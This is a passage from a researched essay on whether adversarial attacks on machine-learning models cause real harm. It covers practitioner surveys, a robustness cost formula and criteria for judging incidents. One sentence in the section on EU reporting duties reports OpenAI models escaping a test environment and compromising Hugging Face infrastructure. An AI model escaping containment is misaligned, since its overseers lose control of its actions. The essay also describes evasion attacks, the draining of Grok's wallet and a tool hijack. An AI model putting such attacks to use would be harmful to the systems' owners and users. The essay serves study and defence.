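If striped paint saves a Russian truck from a Ukrainian drone, the driver survives and the Ukrainian army loses the target and perhaps the drone. It seems odd to call that harm in the same sense as a theft. This distinction is consistent with the law of war, since the 1977 additional protocol to the Geneva Conventions expressly permits camouflage and decoys.

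But a lawful act can still hurt people. The truck may be carrying shells that will later kill someone. The Tu-95 bombers at Engels-2 launch cruise missiles at Ukrainian cities, so if tyres had deflected even one strike, people would have been harmed in the spared bomber's next attack. To count this as harm from a fooled model, an investigator would have to show that the incoming missile missed because of the tyres and that the surviving aircraft then did additional damage. No public account of the tyres or the stripes establishes that they caused a miss.

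The same reasoning applies to surveillance. When police fail to read a plate, the missing record matters little in itself. It harms someone if the car was stolen or its driver had just run a person over. It may also protect someone, such as a woman whose former husband is using his access to the system to follow her.

Bystanders have the strongest claim of harm, because they gain nothing from the deception. Branka Marijan, a Canadian researcher on military technology, told journalists in a report carried by Modern Ghana that a drone model trained too aggressively to recognise striped trucks could start flagging a logo on a civilian vehicle. The Russians who painted the trucks would then have endangered a delivery driver without causing the drone to miss any target. None of the reports on the striped trucks describes a drone striking a civilian vehicle for this reason.

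## Surveys of practitioners and models of attackers' costs

Companies may keep quiet about attacks on their models, but their staff might report them in an anonymous survey. Researchers have surveyed people who build or protect machine learning systems several times since 2020. They mostly asked how much respondents knew or worried about attacks, and much less often whether respondents had seen one.

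### What practitioners know and fear

For *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020), Kumar, Nyström and colleagues interviewed developers and security staff at 28 organisations, 22 of them in sensitive fields such as finance, healthcare and government. All 28 considered the security of their AI systems important, but only five had a working knowledge of attacks on machine learning, and only six were ready to assign staff to the problem. One security analyst said attacks on models looked "futuristic" and was more worried about targeted phishing and malware.

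Of the 25 organisations that gave a usable answer, 22 said they lacked the right tools to protect their models, though the paper's introduction gives the figure as 25 out of 28. *The Practical Divide between Adversarial ML Research and Security Practice* (Anderson, 2021) cites a survey figure of "almost 90%", which fits either version.

Kumar and colleagues also asked each organisation to pick the attack that would affect it most. Ten chose poisoning of their training data, six chose theft of their model, and two chose adversarial examples. None chose physical adversarial examples, perhaps because none of the organisations made cars or drones. The published answers total 29, one more than the number of organisations. Because the question was about damage, an organisation could have chosen poisoning even if it thought evasion was far more common.

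In *I Never Thought About Securing My Machine Learning Systems* (2021), Boenisch, Battis and colleagues used an online questionnaire that explained four kinds of attack, including evasion, in case participants knew an attack but not its name. Almost two thirds rated security as important or very important, but 24% had never heard of any of the four attacks, according to *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025). Awareness rose with years of experience in machine learning but not with academic education.

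*Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026), a more recent survey, had only 12 participants. Those who had studied or worked in cybersecurity were more concerned about attacks, while a background in machine learning made no detectable difference. With so few participants, the survey could easily have missed a real difference. The researchers recruited some of the participants through a 2023 conference, so the answers may be much older than the paper.

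How much people worry about an attack can depend on whether they have read about it. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022) tested for this in *Machine Learning Security in Industry* by including a made-up threat, in which a pattern in the training data would delete the finished model. Participants rated it less relevant than the real attacks, but some reported high concern about it.

### Who has seen an attack

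Grosse and colleagues also asked about experience. Their sample of 139 practitioners was larger than the 83 they report for Boenisch and colleagues, and 24 of them (17.3%) said that they had encountered a circumvention of their AI systems. That would be a high rate if all 24 had seen attacks on models, but their descriptions were of quite different things:

| What the participant described | Replies |
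|---|---|
| Nothing, or too little to classify | 9 |
| Data breach or privacy problem | 6 |
| Other ordinary attack, such as stealing computing power | 4 |
| Evasion | 3 |
| Poisoning | 2 |

Two of the three participants who reported evasion described autonomous vehicles that had misread images and planned dangerous paths, but they doubted that anyone had caused the errors on purpose. The third described job seekers who spammed a recruitment system to work out the best strategy, and gave no indication that the job seekers had computed anything. So only one person in 139 reported an evasion without doubting that it was deliberate.

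The table may leave out some cases. One participant mentioned a case of coordinated evasion, in the broad sense, only when asked later about a different kind of attack. Users had tested which comments would trigger the company's spam and abuse filters, then shared what they had learned, much as Roblox players did.

The sample probably overstates how common attacks are. Grosse and colleagues recruited partly through online communities, including one for a toolkit that tests models against attacks. Nine people who looked at the questionnaire declined because they lacked knowledge or experience of the subject or thought it irrelevant to their work. On the other hand, people can't report attacks they don't notice, and most of the security engineers in Kumar and colleagues' study had no means of detecting an attack on a model.

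The strongest testimony about criminals comes from one of the 15 interviews in *Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning* (Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues, 2021). A participant who worked in cybersecurity reported seeing "common criminals" commit semi-automated fraud by exploiting gaps in AI systems or the processes around them. The participant said that there were plenty of deliberate cases, but that the criminals had probably never heard of adversarial machine learning and none had taken a systematic scientific approach. The paper does not give the number of cases or the size of any losses.

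Seven of the 15 practitioners doubted that attackers had the motive or ability to attack their models. All 15 worked at European start-ups with fewer than 200 employees. Bieringer and colleagues also approached two large multinationals, but both refused after assessing the risk, so the study includes no companies of that size, which may have the most to hide.

The most common reason participants in the larger survey gave for dismissing evasion, in 11 replies, was that an outsider could not get at the model's inputs. *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023) suggests that this low concern may be justified, because companies give outsiders so little access to their models. But Apruzzese and colleagues cite a 2021 study of phone apps that use machine learning, in which 41% of the apps had no protection for their models.

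### Gartner's forecast

In 2020 the research company Gartner predicted that 30% of cyberattacks would by 2022 involve poisoned training data, stolen models or adversarial examples, according to Apruzzese and colleagues. Their keyword search of the AI Incident Database in August 2022 matched only 0.5% of the reports. The comparison is rough, because the database collects failures of AI systems, most of which are not cyberattacks.

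In the survey by Grosse and colleagues, also from 2022, five of the 15 circumventions with a usable description were attacks on machine learning. That is a third, close to Gartner's figure, but Grosse and colleagues asked only about AI systems, while Gartner's forecast covered all cyberattacks, including password theft and ransomware at companies that had no machine learning models.

Neither source measures the share that Gartner predicted, but the forecast was almost certainly far too high. If nearly a third of cyberattacks had involved these methods, security companies would have been dealing with them every day. In July 2022, a member of Sophos's AI team wrote on Twitter that adversarial examples were not the company's primary concern. The team's head, Konstantin Berlin, asked "why prioritize this one?" when many attacks that were more common already got past detectors.

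### Cheaper ways in

Apruzzese and colleagues also quote Berlin on the economics of cybercrime. He said that the expense lies in building a tool that produces many different attacks without leaving a recognisable mark on all of them, not in computing an adversarial example. A criminal who can already get past the detector has little reason to pay for such a tool.

Gilmer and colleagues had made a broader version of this argument in 2018. They examined the scenarios that researchers used to justify their work on tiny perturbations and asked whether an attacker with the stated goal would use such perturbations rather than a method that involved no machine learning.

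One was the altered stop sign. They thought the attacker would do better to knock the sign over. Self-driving car makers have to plan for missing signs anyway, because some blow down in the wind. At a checkpoint with a face recognition camera and a guard, a good prosthetic mask could fool both, while computed patterns on glasses would fool only the camera. Malware writers can encrypt their code and change it from copy to copy, so they have no reason to limit themselves to a few small changes.

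Raff and colleagues make the same point about medicine. Researchers have shown that a perturbation can change a model's diagnosis of a scan from benign to cancerous. But someone able to alter the scan undetected could probably alter the patient's written record, with the same result and much less effort.

These arguments depend on the situation, and in some situations computation is the easier method. In the Gmail study, for example, anyone could download the file-type model, so computing a few bytes was the easy way to mislead it.

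In *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020) examined machine learning systems with millions of users, with full access to the software and models. Evtimov had earlier helped design stickers that made a classifier label a stop sign as a speed limit sign, so he was unlikely to dismiss computed attacks. The team concluded, largely as Gilmer and colleagues had, that much less sophisticated attacks were more probable and just as hard to stop.

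Many of the weaknesses they found were in the ordinary code that combined the outputs of several models. For instance, if a model meant to reject invalid inputs lets one through, the next model receives an input it was never designed to handle. An attacker can exploit this without perturbing the input, and making each model more accurate does not fix it.

Evtimov and colleagues also found that attackers seldom succeeded on their first attempt, even when they knew every component and parameter. They therefore recommend that a system stop answering after several suspicious inputs. They do not name the product they tested or say how many attacks they tried, and the attackers were researchers. The paper gives an informed account of where such a system is weak, but it does not report what criminals had done to it.

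After attacking Microsoft's systems with the company's approval, Anderson concluded that ordinary measures such as access control and permissions were still the most important protection for systems that used machine learning.

### The spammer who can't tell what went wrong

Facebook's four layers of defence against spam also make attacks harder because a blocked spammer typically can't tell which layer was responsible. Suppose, as an invented example, that each of the first three layers independently stops half of all spam posts and the image classifier stops 90% of those that reach it. One post in 80 gets through. If a spammer then computes a perturbation that fools the classifier every time, one post in eight gets through, ten times as many as before.

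But the spammer doesn't know that the perturbation is perfect. Seven posts in eight still disappear, so a spammer who gave up if the first ten posts all failed would abandon a perfect attack about 26% of the time (0.875¹⁰). The spammer may also lose an account with each failure, and replacing accounts takes money or work.

The real system is harder to understand than this. Apruzzese and colleagues explain that the layers share information, so an account that looks slightly suspicious may have a lower limit on how fast it can post. A separate stage decides whether to ban the user, remove the post, ask for proof that the user is human, or wait. If the earlier layers are working, most of the violations that reach the image classifier, the kind of model that researchers attack, are small-scale ones by real users rather than organised spammers.

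### When a robust model pays for itself

The defender has costs too. A robust model is usually less accurate on ordinary inputs, so a company that installs one accepts more everyday mistakes in return for fewer successful attacks. Raff and colleagues wrote down the point at which the two balance, using five quantities:

- A is the accuracy of the ordinary model.
- p is the share of all inputs that are attacks.
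- n is the cost of an ordinary mistake.
- a is the cost of a successful attack.
- z is the accuracy that the company gives up by choosing the robust model.

Leaving out the cost of training, the two models are equally good when

n(1 − p)(1 − A) + ap = n(1 − p)(1 − A + z) + ap(1 − A + z).

The left side is the average cost per input with the ordinary model, which gets a fraction 1 − A of the honest inputs wrong and is fooled by every attack. The right side is the same average with the robust model, whose error rate on honest inputs is higher by z. Attacks on the robust model succeed only at that error rate.

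Subtracting n(1 − p)(1 − A) from both sides leaves

ap = n(1 − p)z + ap(1 − A + z).

Collecting the terms that contain z gives apA = z[n(1 − p) + ap], and therefore

z = apA / (n(1 − p) + ap).

The quantity z is the largest loss of accuracy worth accepting for robustness. Suppose the ordinary model is 95% accurate, 1% of inputs are attacks, and an attack does as much harm as an ordinary mistake. Then z is 0.01 × 0.95 = 0.0095, or 0.95 percentage points, so the robust model has to be at least 94.05% accurate. In 10,000 decisions, the ordinary model would make 495 mistakes on the 9,900 ordinary inputs and get all 100 attacks wrong, for a total of 595 errors. A robust model with 94.05% accuracy would also make 595 errors.

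Attacks can cost far more than mistakes. Raff and colleagues give the example of a loan approved in error. An honest borrower may pay the money back, or a court may order it, but a fraudster may already have moved it to a country that won't cooperate. If an attack costs 100 times as much as an ordinary mistake, z rises to almost 48 points. For a model that is 95% accurate, the formula gives these limits, in percentage points:

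| Share of inputs that are attacks | Attack costs the same as a mistake | 10 times as much | 100 times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.94 |
| 0.1% | 0.10 | 0.94 | 8.6 |
| 1% | 0.95 | 8.7 | 47.7 |

The last figure is not a reason to install a model that is right 47% of the time. If the decision is yes or no, a coin toss would be right more often. By the same arithmetic, it would also cost less than the ordinary model, because it would stop half the attacks. A company in that position needs to change the whole system, perhaps by having people check the decisions.

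Training a robust model also costs more. Raff and colleagues say it can easily take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary training. If the extra cost is k per prediction over the model's working life, the numerator becomes apA − k. If attacks cost $1 each and make up 1% of inputs, and the model is 95% accurate, apA is 0.95 cents. Robust training isn't worth buying if it adds more than that to the cost of each prediction, even with no loss of accuracy.

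Raff and colleagues conclude that most companies should not build robust models. The researchers prefer to reduce p in other ways, such as requiring a credit card to sign up, adding hand-written rules, or retraining the model every few months so that old attacks stop working.

### Who supplies the attack rate

The formula's reliability depends on the value of p, which Raff and colleagues describe in words for different attackers. They say these ratings rest partly on their own judgement. For evasion, they rate p as "low" for a black-box attacker and "medium" for one who knows something about the model. For a white-box attacker, they put p at about zero, because someone who has obtained the model's parameters has probably broken into the company already and has easier ways to do harm. This reasoning is reasonable for a model on a private server, but much less so for one that the owner has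 published or installed on customers' machines.

In the table, when an attack costs a company 100 times as much as a mistake, raising p from 0.01% to 1% raises the acceptable loss of accuracy from under one percentage point to almost 48. Few companies could say which of those two rates is closer to their own.

Raff and colleagues suggest measuring how common attacks are by having people carefully check a random sample of the model's decisions. If they check 3,000 and find no attacks, the company can be 95% confident that attacks make up less than about 0.1% of inputs. Even at 0.1%, a robust model could be worth a loss of 8.6 points if attacks are very expensive for the company. The checkers also have to tell attacks from ordinary mistakes. A model with 95% accuracy would make about 150 mistakes in 3,000 decisions, and a computed perturbation might look just like one of them. If the checkers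 can't separate the two, they can conclude only that attacks are no more common than errors.

The formula also assumes that every attack on the ordinary model works, which favours the robust one, and that the robust model does no worse on attacks than on honest inputs, a much better result than existing defences achieve. It treats p as fixed, although attackers respond to what they find. If a robust model stops one kind of fraud, the fraudsters may give up, but they may instead switch to stolen passwords, in which case the company saves less than the formula predicts. If an ordinary model proves easy to fool, others may copy the attack, which would raise p.

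### Planning for the worst case

Many security researchers think defenders shouldn't start from an estimate of today's attack rate. As Apruzzese and colleagues summarise this position, a defender should test a model against the strongest plausible attacker and not rely on keeping the model secret. Attackers choose which weaknesses to exploit, so one that nobody has used may become popular as soon as someone shows that exploiting it is profitable.

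In *Hacking AI*, a guide for policymakers from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2020) expected attacks on machine learning to become common because they were easy to make and hard to defend against. As a demonstration, his team altered a photograph of a university building so that an image classifier labeled it a triceratops with 99.9% confidence. The program that altered the photograph was no more than 20 lines long and ran in about a second.

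The team had an exact copy of the classifier, though, and did not have to get the picture into anybody's system. Lohn acknowledges that delivering an attack and making it do damage can be much harder than computing it. Berlin made a similar point about the cost of engineering. Lohn mainly recommends that systems have backups and human oversight, so that fooling one model does not lead to disaster. This is compatible with what Raff and colleagues recommend.

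The cost of engineering may be falling. After Berlin wrote in 2022, Sophos found a malware laboratory where criminals had already built many of the tools they would need for adversarial attacks, although nothing Sophos reported shows that they computed perturbations.

Even if computing an adversarial attack never gets cheaper, the alternatives can become more expensive. Suppose it costs a fraudster $2,000 to get into a bank by tricking an employee and $20,000 to get in by fooling its fraud model. The fraudster will trick the employee. But if better training and security keys raise the cost of that to $50,000, fooling the model becomes the cheaper option, even though the model hasn't changed. Raff and colleagues accept this argument, and warn that if a company improves only its ordinary security, an adversarial attack "will eventually become the lowest-effort attack vector". The present scarcity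 of such attacks is therefore a poor guide to the future, at least for well-defended targets.

The formula can represent the worst case as a rare attack that does enormous harm. If one input in a million is an attack, and a successful attack does a million times as much harm as an ordinary mistake, then a 95% accurate model is worth replacing with a robust one even if accuracy falls by 47.5 percentage points. But both numbers are guesses, and a planner who wants a robust model can always justify one by assuming a more harmful attack. The argument is most convincing where the possible damage is known to be severe and the attacker is known to be capable, as with weapons or power grids.

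Raff and colleagues exempt three groups from their general advice: governments and their suppliers, banks and other targets that offer attackers a high potential reward, and companies whose models other businesses build into their own products. They advise these organisations to list the models they use and the plausible attacks on each, and to make models robust only where the risk is highest.

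## How to judge a reported case

Reports of fooled models often put laboratory tests, ordinary thefts and real attacks under the same label. Five questions help to tell them apart, and it makes sense to ask them in order because the early ones are easier to answer. For example, if a company agreed to a test of its own system, nobody needs to trace the attacker or add up the losses.

### Was the target in real use, and was its owner unwilling?

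Raff and colleagues treat an event as real-world only if it happened to an organisation that "did not desire the events to happen". This rules out the Gmail study, which reached a live service with the Gmail team's permission. Skylight Cyber's bypass of Cylance's antivirus software is less clear, because Cylance had not agreed to it but the researchers attacked only their own copies of the software.

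The best evidence is a statement from the system's owner that the attack reached the service its customers were using and that nobody had approved it. Without such a statement, dates and version numbers can help show whether the attacker targeted the live system or a copy. A video of a successful attack usually can't establish whether the system was live or whether anyone had approved the attack.

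### Did an altered input make the model err?

An attacker who gets into a system with a stolen password may not have needed to fool a model. To find out whether an altered input caused a model's error, an investigator can run the attacker's version and an unaltered version through the same model. If the model gets only the altered version wrong, the alteration caused the error. If it gets both wrong, the model was already inaccurate on that input. Such failures are common enough. For example, the detectors that McFadden and colleagues tested missed most of the unaltered Android malware from 2022.

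Testing a reported attack on a language model takes repeated trials, because the model can respond differently to the same text. Nobody can run these trials for the attack that emptied Grok's wallet, because the attacker deleted the message.

The comparison requires the exact file, because a screenshot can lose the faint details that matter. It also requires the exact model that made the error, which a company may no longer have if it retrains its models every few months. After a serious incident involving a high-risk AI system, Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires the provider to inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes.

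### Proving where an input came from

To answer the narrow question, an investigator also has to show that somebody computed the change. Apruzzese and colleagues thought only the attacker could know this for certain, because a file doesn't record whether its pixels were chosen using a gradient or by a lucky guess. Several methods can still show that one explanation is much more likely than the other.

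An investigator who has the unaltered original can subtract it from the attacker's version to isolate the change, then compare it with the gradient of a model the attacker might have used. In a linear classifier with 1,000 inputs, like the one in the worked example on how small changes add up, random changes would move about 500 inputs in the direction that helps the attacker, give or take 16. If 600 had moved that way, chance would be a very poor explanation. If the attacker had computed the change from the model's own weights, all 1,000 would have. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to change together, so an investigator would need a wider margin in a real case than in this example.

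This test only works if the investigator guesses the right model, and the attacker may have built a transfer attack using privately trained substitute models. Phishing is one of the more promising areas for the test because the genuine logo is usually public. Researchers could test the logos that Ji and colleagues found suspicious, although resizing and compression would obscure the result.

Software can also learn to recognise the output of a known tool, as LightShed did with Nightshade. The output of a criminal's private tool would be harder to recognise, because investigators couldn't run the tool to produce training examples.

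Logs can expose a black-box attack in progress if they show similar queries of the kind that the monitor built by Eykholt and colleagues looked for. But in a transfer attack, the victim may receive only the finished input. The best evidence would then be the attacker's code, like the malware laboratory that Sophos found, or a confession.

### What shows intent and coordination?

Models make plenty of mistakes that nobody planned, such as misjudging the distance to a patterned fence.

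Signs of intent include a series of variants that get closer to success, preparations that make sense only if the attacker expected the model to err, and a way to collect the proceeds. The membership token that Grok's wallet received before the theft looks like such a preparation.

Investigators have to link separate attacks to show that they were coordinated. Unit 42 looks for shared technical traces, similar methods, the same target or industry, and attacks close together in time. Its analysts also have to explain why they think the link is more than coincidence. In one example, two financial institutions encounter files with the same hash (a fingerprint computed from a file's contents), and a blog post connects that hash to a suspected phishing campaign.

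Hashes are less useful for linking attacks that use evasive inputs, because changing a single byte gives a file a completely different hash. If an attacker computes a new perturbation for each victim, no two files will have the same hash. Investigators then need links that are harder to change, such as payment accounts, web domains or the apps behind a QR code. Shared wording is weak evidence on its own because people copy text from one another.

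A case can qualify as a coordinated attack even if the culprit is unknown. *Six Signals for Threat Attribution* describes three levels of attribution that the scholars Thomas Rid and Ben Buchanan proposed, which roughly cover how an attack worked, how the attackers organised it, and who was responsible and why. Each level needs different evidence. For example, nobody has publicly identified the person who hijacked Cline's coding tool, but the altered release was plainly an attack.

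### What harm followed, and who confirmed it?

Governments have published definitions of harm from AI that cover failures of all kinds, not only attacks. The EU AI Act defines a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of EU law protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment (DLA Piper, 2025). According to Hunton's *European Commission Opens Consultation on EU AI Act Serious Incident Guidance*, the draft guidance on the law counts misclassifications as incidents or malfunctions, so an attack that fools a classifier could qualify as a serious incident if the harm was serious enough.

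The OECD's *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (2024) sets a lower threshold for an ordinary "AI incident" and has separate categories for serious incidents and disasters. In the wording beSpacific reproduces, an incident includes any injury, any disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of labour and intellectual property rights, and harm to property, communities or the environment. An "AI hazard" is an event that could plausibly lead to such harm. These definitions are proposals, and each country can decide how much to cover. The European Commission (2025) tried to align its draft guidance with the definitions wherever possible.

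The 2025 NIST taxonomy sorts attacks by the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge, and does not require a minimum level of harm.

| Category | Must harm have happened? | Must someone have attacked? | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU "serious incident" | Yes, and most kinds must be serious | No | Binding law, with key parts postponed |
| OECD "AI incident" | Yes | No | Proposal |
| OECD "AI hazard" | No | No | Proposal |
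| NIST's attack types | No | Yes | Technical reference |

No single category in the table is enough to identify a harmful attack on a model. The OECD's definition of an incident covers the "development, use or malfunction" of AI, so a deepfake that deceives an accountant can count as an incident even if no model made a mistake. NIST's categories include attacks that hurt nobody.

The European reporting duty also covers fewer systems than it appears to. Article 73 was due to apply from August 2, 2026. In July, the European Union kept the article's wording but postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. Those rules now start in December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses, and in August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Until then, it's hard to see which systems the duty could cover. Systems already on the market by those dates are exempt unless their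 design changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

Even then, Article 73 won't cover many of the attacks that matter here. The list of sensitive uses leaves out systems that only confirm that people are who they claim to be, so a fraud against a European version of the Shanghai tax office's face check might never have to be reported. Spam filters aren't on the list either.

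Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) says that OpenAI told both the AI Office and the public, and argues that the law may not require reports of future incidents.

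Someone must also confirm that the harm occurred. The online tracker *AI Hacking Incidents* has a scale that could be adapted for this, although it grades whether attackers used AI, not what victims lost. A "confirmed" case needs a statement from the AI provider, the victim, a government or the main investigator, backed by evidence such as logs. A "strong" case depends on a credible security company's inference. A "suspected" case has thin evidence, for example from one secondary source or from the attacker. The tracker lists 31 cases whose only source is an incident database.

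A scale for harm should grade the evidence that a loss occurred separately from the evidence for its size. For example, Bankr's founder confirmed the theft from Grok's wallet, but published estimates of the amount stolen differ.

### Would the harm have happened without the model's error?

To decide whether a model's error led to the harm, an investigator only has to consider the route the attacker actually took. If a burglar picks a lock, the lock's failure let him in, even if he would otherwise have broken a window. Easier routes matter to a company deciding what to fix, which is why Raff and colleagues give them so much weight.

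The best test of whether a model's error caused the harm is to replay the attack with the model's answer corrected. Suppose a criminal gets a malicious attachment through Gmail by making the file-type model misidentify it. Investigators could send the same file to the scanner that should have received it. If that scanner also misses the malware, the attachment would have got through even without the model's error.

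The error is often one of several causes, as it probably was in the Cline case. It can be necessary for the harm without being the main cause, so a fair account mentions both the error and the other causes.

Regulators accept weaker evidence of causation. The law firm Latham & Watkins reports that an indirect link is enough under the draft EU guidance. The EU AI Act requires a provider to report an incident as soon as it has established a link or a "reasonable likelihood" of one, and at most 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is 10 days if somebody has died, and two for a widespread breach of the law or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. This standard of evidence is sensible for a warning system, in which a false alarm does little harm, but it is too low for concluding that an attack caused a particular loss.

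### What silence is worth

A lack of reported attacks is also evidence, but its strength depends on how likely each attack was to be reported. Nobody has measured that probability, so the following figures are illustrative.

Let q be the chance that someone discovers a given attack and publishes it. If attacks come to light independently, the chance that n attacks produce no reports at all is

(1 − q)ⁿ.

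If q is 5%, the chance of seeing no reports is 5.1% after 58 attacks and just below 5% after 59. By the common statistical standard of 5%, an absence of reports is therefore compatible with up to 58 attacks. If q is 50%, it is compatible with at most four.

| Chance that an attack becomes public | Largest number of attacks compatible with silence |
|---|---|
| 1% | 298 |
| 5% | 58 |
| 10% | 28 |
| 50% | 4 |

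A value of q as low as 5% is plausible. The victim has to notice the loss, trace it to a fooled model and make the case public. If the chances of these are 90%, 20% and 30%, q is 5.4%. A bigger loss is easier to notice but not necessarily easier to trace. A bank that lost $50 million would certainly notice, but it might still record the loss as identity theft.

The assumption that attacks are detected independently is doubtful. If there is a 20% chance that investigators have no means of recognising computed perturbations, and so miss every such attack, the chance of no reports is at least 20% however many attacks occur. The absence of reports then can't rule out any number of attacks at the 5% level. On the other hand, one arrest might expose everything a gang has done. The limits in the table would then apply to the number of gangs, each of which could have carried out many attacks.

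A new law may make a lack of reported attacks stronger evidence that they aren't happening. Since September 11, 2026, companies that sell products with digital elements in the EU have had to tell the authorities when they learn that an attacker is exploiting a flaw in one. ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026), a factsheet from the EU's cybersecurity agency, lists deadlines of 24 hours for an early warning and 72 hours for an initial assessment. Antivirus software is such a product, so if criminals began using something like the Cylance bypass today, the software's maker would presumably have to report it.

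But these reports go to ENISA and national response teams, not the public. The deadlines start only when the company becomes aware of the attack, so attacks that nobody notices go unreported.

### Eight cases compared

The table applies the five questions to eight of the cases. "Unknown" means that the public evidence doesn't settle the point.

| Case | Real use, unwilling owner? | Did an altered input fool a model? | Intent and coordination? | Confirmed harm? | Did the harm depend on the error? | Verdict |
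|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gmail study | In use, but the owner agreed | Yes, computed | Research only | None | No harm | Demonstration |
| Disguised adverts on Chinese social media | Yes | Probably, with simple edits | Both; one group used 1,314 accounts | Not measured | Probably | Coordinated attack, harm unknown |
| Phishing pages | Yes | It left the detector unsure | Intent clear, coordination unknown | None documented | Unknown | Attempted evasion |
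| Tax-invoice fraud | Yes | Yes, with a hijacked camera's help | Both; two people | Large loss, exact sum unclear | Probably | Coordinated attack with significant harm, in the broad sense |
| Grok's wallet | Yes | Yes, though the message is lost | Intent clear, but a single theft | Yes; most of the money came back | Yes | Harmful attack, not coordinated |
| Tyres on bombers | Yes | Unknown | Organised, but purpose unconfirmed | None documented | Unknown | Unproven |
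| Nightshade | Unknown outside research | Computed, but aimed at training | Both; many users of one tool | None documented | Unknown | Coordinated effort, no known effect |
| Cones on driverless cars | Yes | Probably not | Both, openly | Cars briefly out of use | Probably not | Coordinated disruption, not an evasive input |

Only the tax fraud passes on all five questions, though nothing suggests that the fraudsters computed a perturbation. That verdict is one of the two hardest to defend, along with the decision not to count the disguised adverts as causing significant harm.

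### The fraud and the hijacked camera

The strongest objection to counting the tax fraud is that it succeeded mainly because of the hijacked camera, which let the fraudsters feed any video they liked into the tax office's software. On this view, they broke into the input channel, and the model was not to blame.

One way to test this is to imagine removing each part of the method in turn. Without the hijacked camera, the pair would have had to hold a screen up to a phone, which liveness checks are supposed to detect. Without the animation, they would have had only still photographs, which can't respond to instructions. As far as the published accounts show, the fraud needed both. The camera delivered the video, but the model still had to classify it as a living person, a step that a stolen password would have bypassed.

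This defence holds only if the liveness check would have rejected something cruder. If court records showed that the software accepted still photographs, or that it never examined the video properly, the objection would be right and the case would be an ordinary security breach. The doubt about the $77 million matters less, because even if that was only the face value of the invoices, the lost tax could still have come to millions.

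### The adverts whose harm nobody measured

Some of the disguised adverts offered child sexual abuse material, so it may seem perverse to describe the harm from them as unknown. Circulating such material harms the children in it, which is clear without a count of viewers.

The objection is right about those adverts, but they haven't been linked to the coordinated attack. The best evidence of coordination comes from the group with 1,314 accounts, and nearly all its pictures were variants of a single image advertising sex apps. The published findings don't show whether that group, or any of the other large ones, also offered abuse material. If one did, and its disguises got the adverts for it past a model, this case would count, like the tax fraud, as a coordinated attack that caused significant harm.

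It's also unclear whether the sites' own models misclassified the pictures, because Yuan, Tang and colleagues tested them on stand-ins for the sites' filters. A picture may have stayed up because a filter misclassified it or because no filter checked it. Baidu's moderation logs from 2018, if they still exist, could show which of the pictures Tieba's filter checked and how it scored them.
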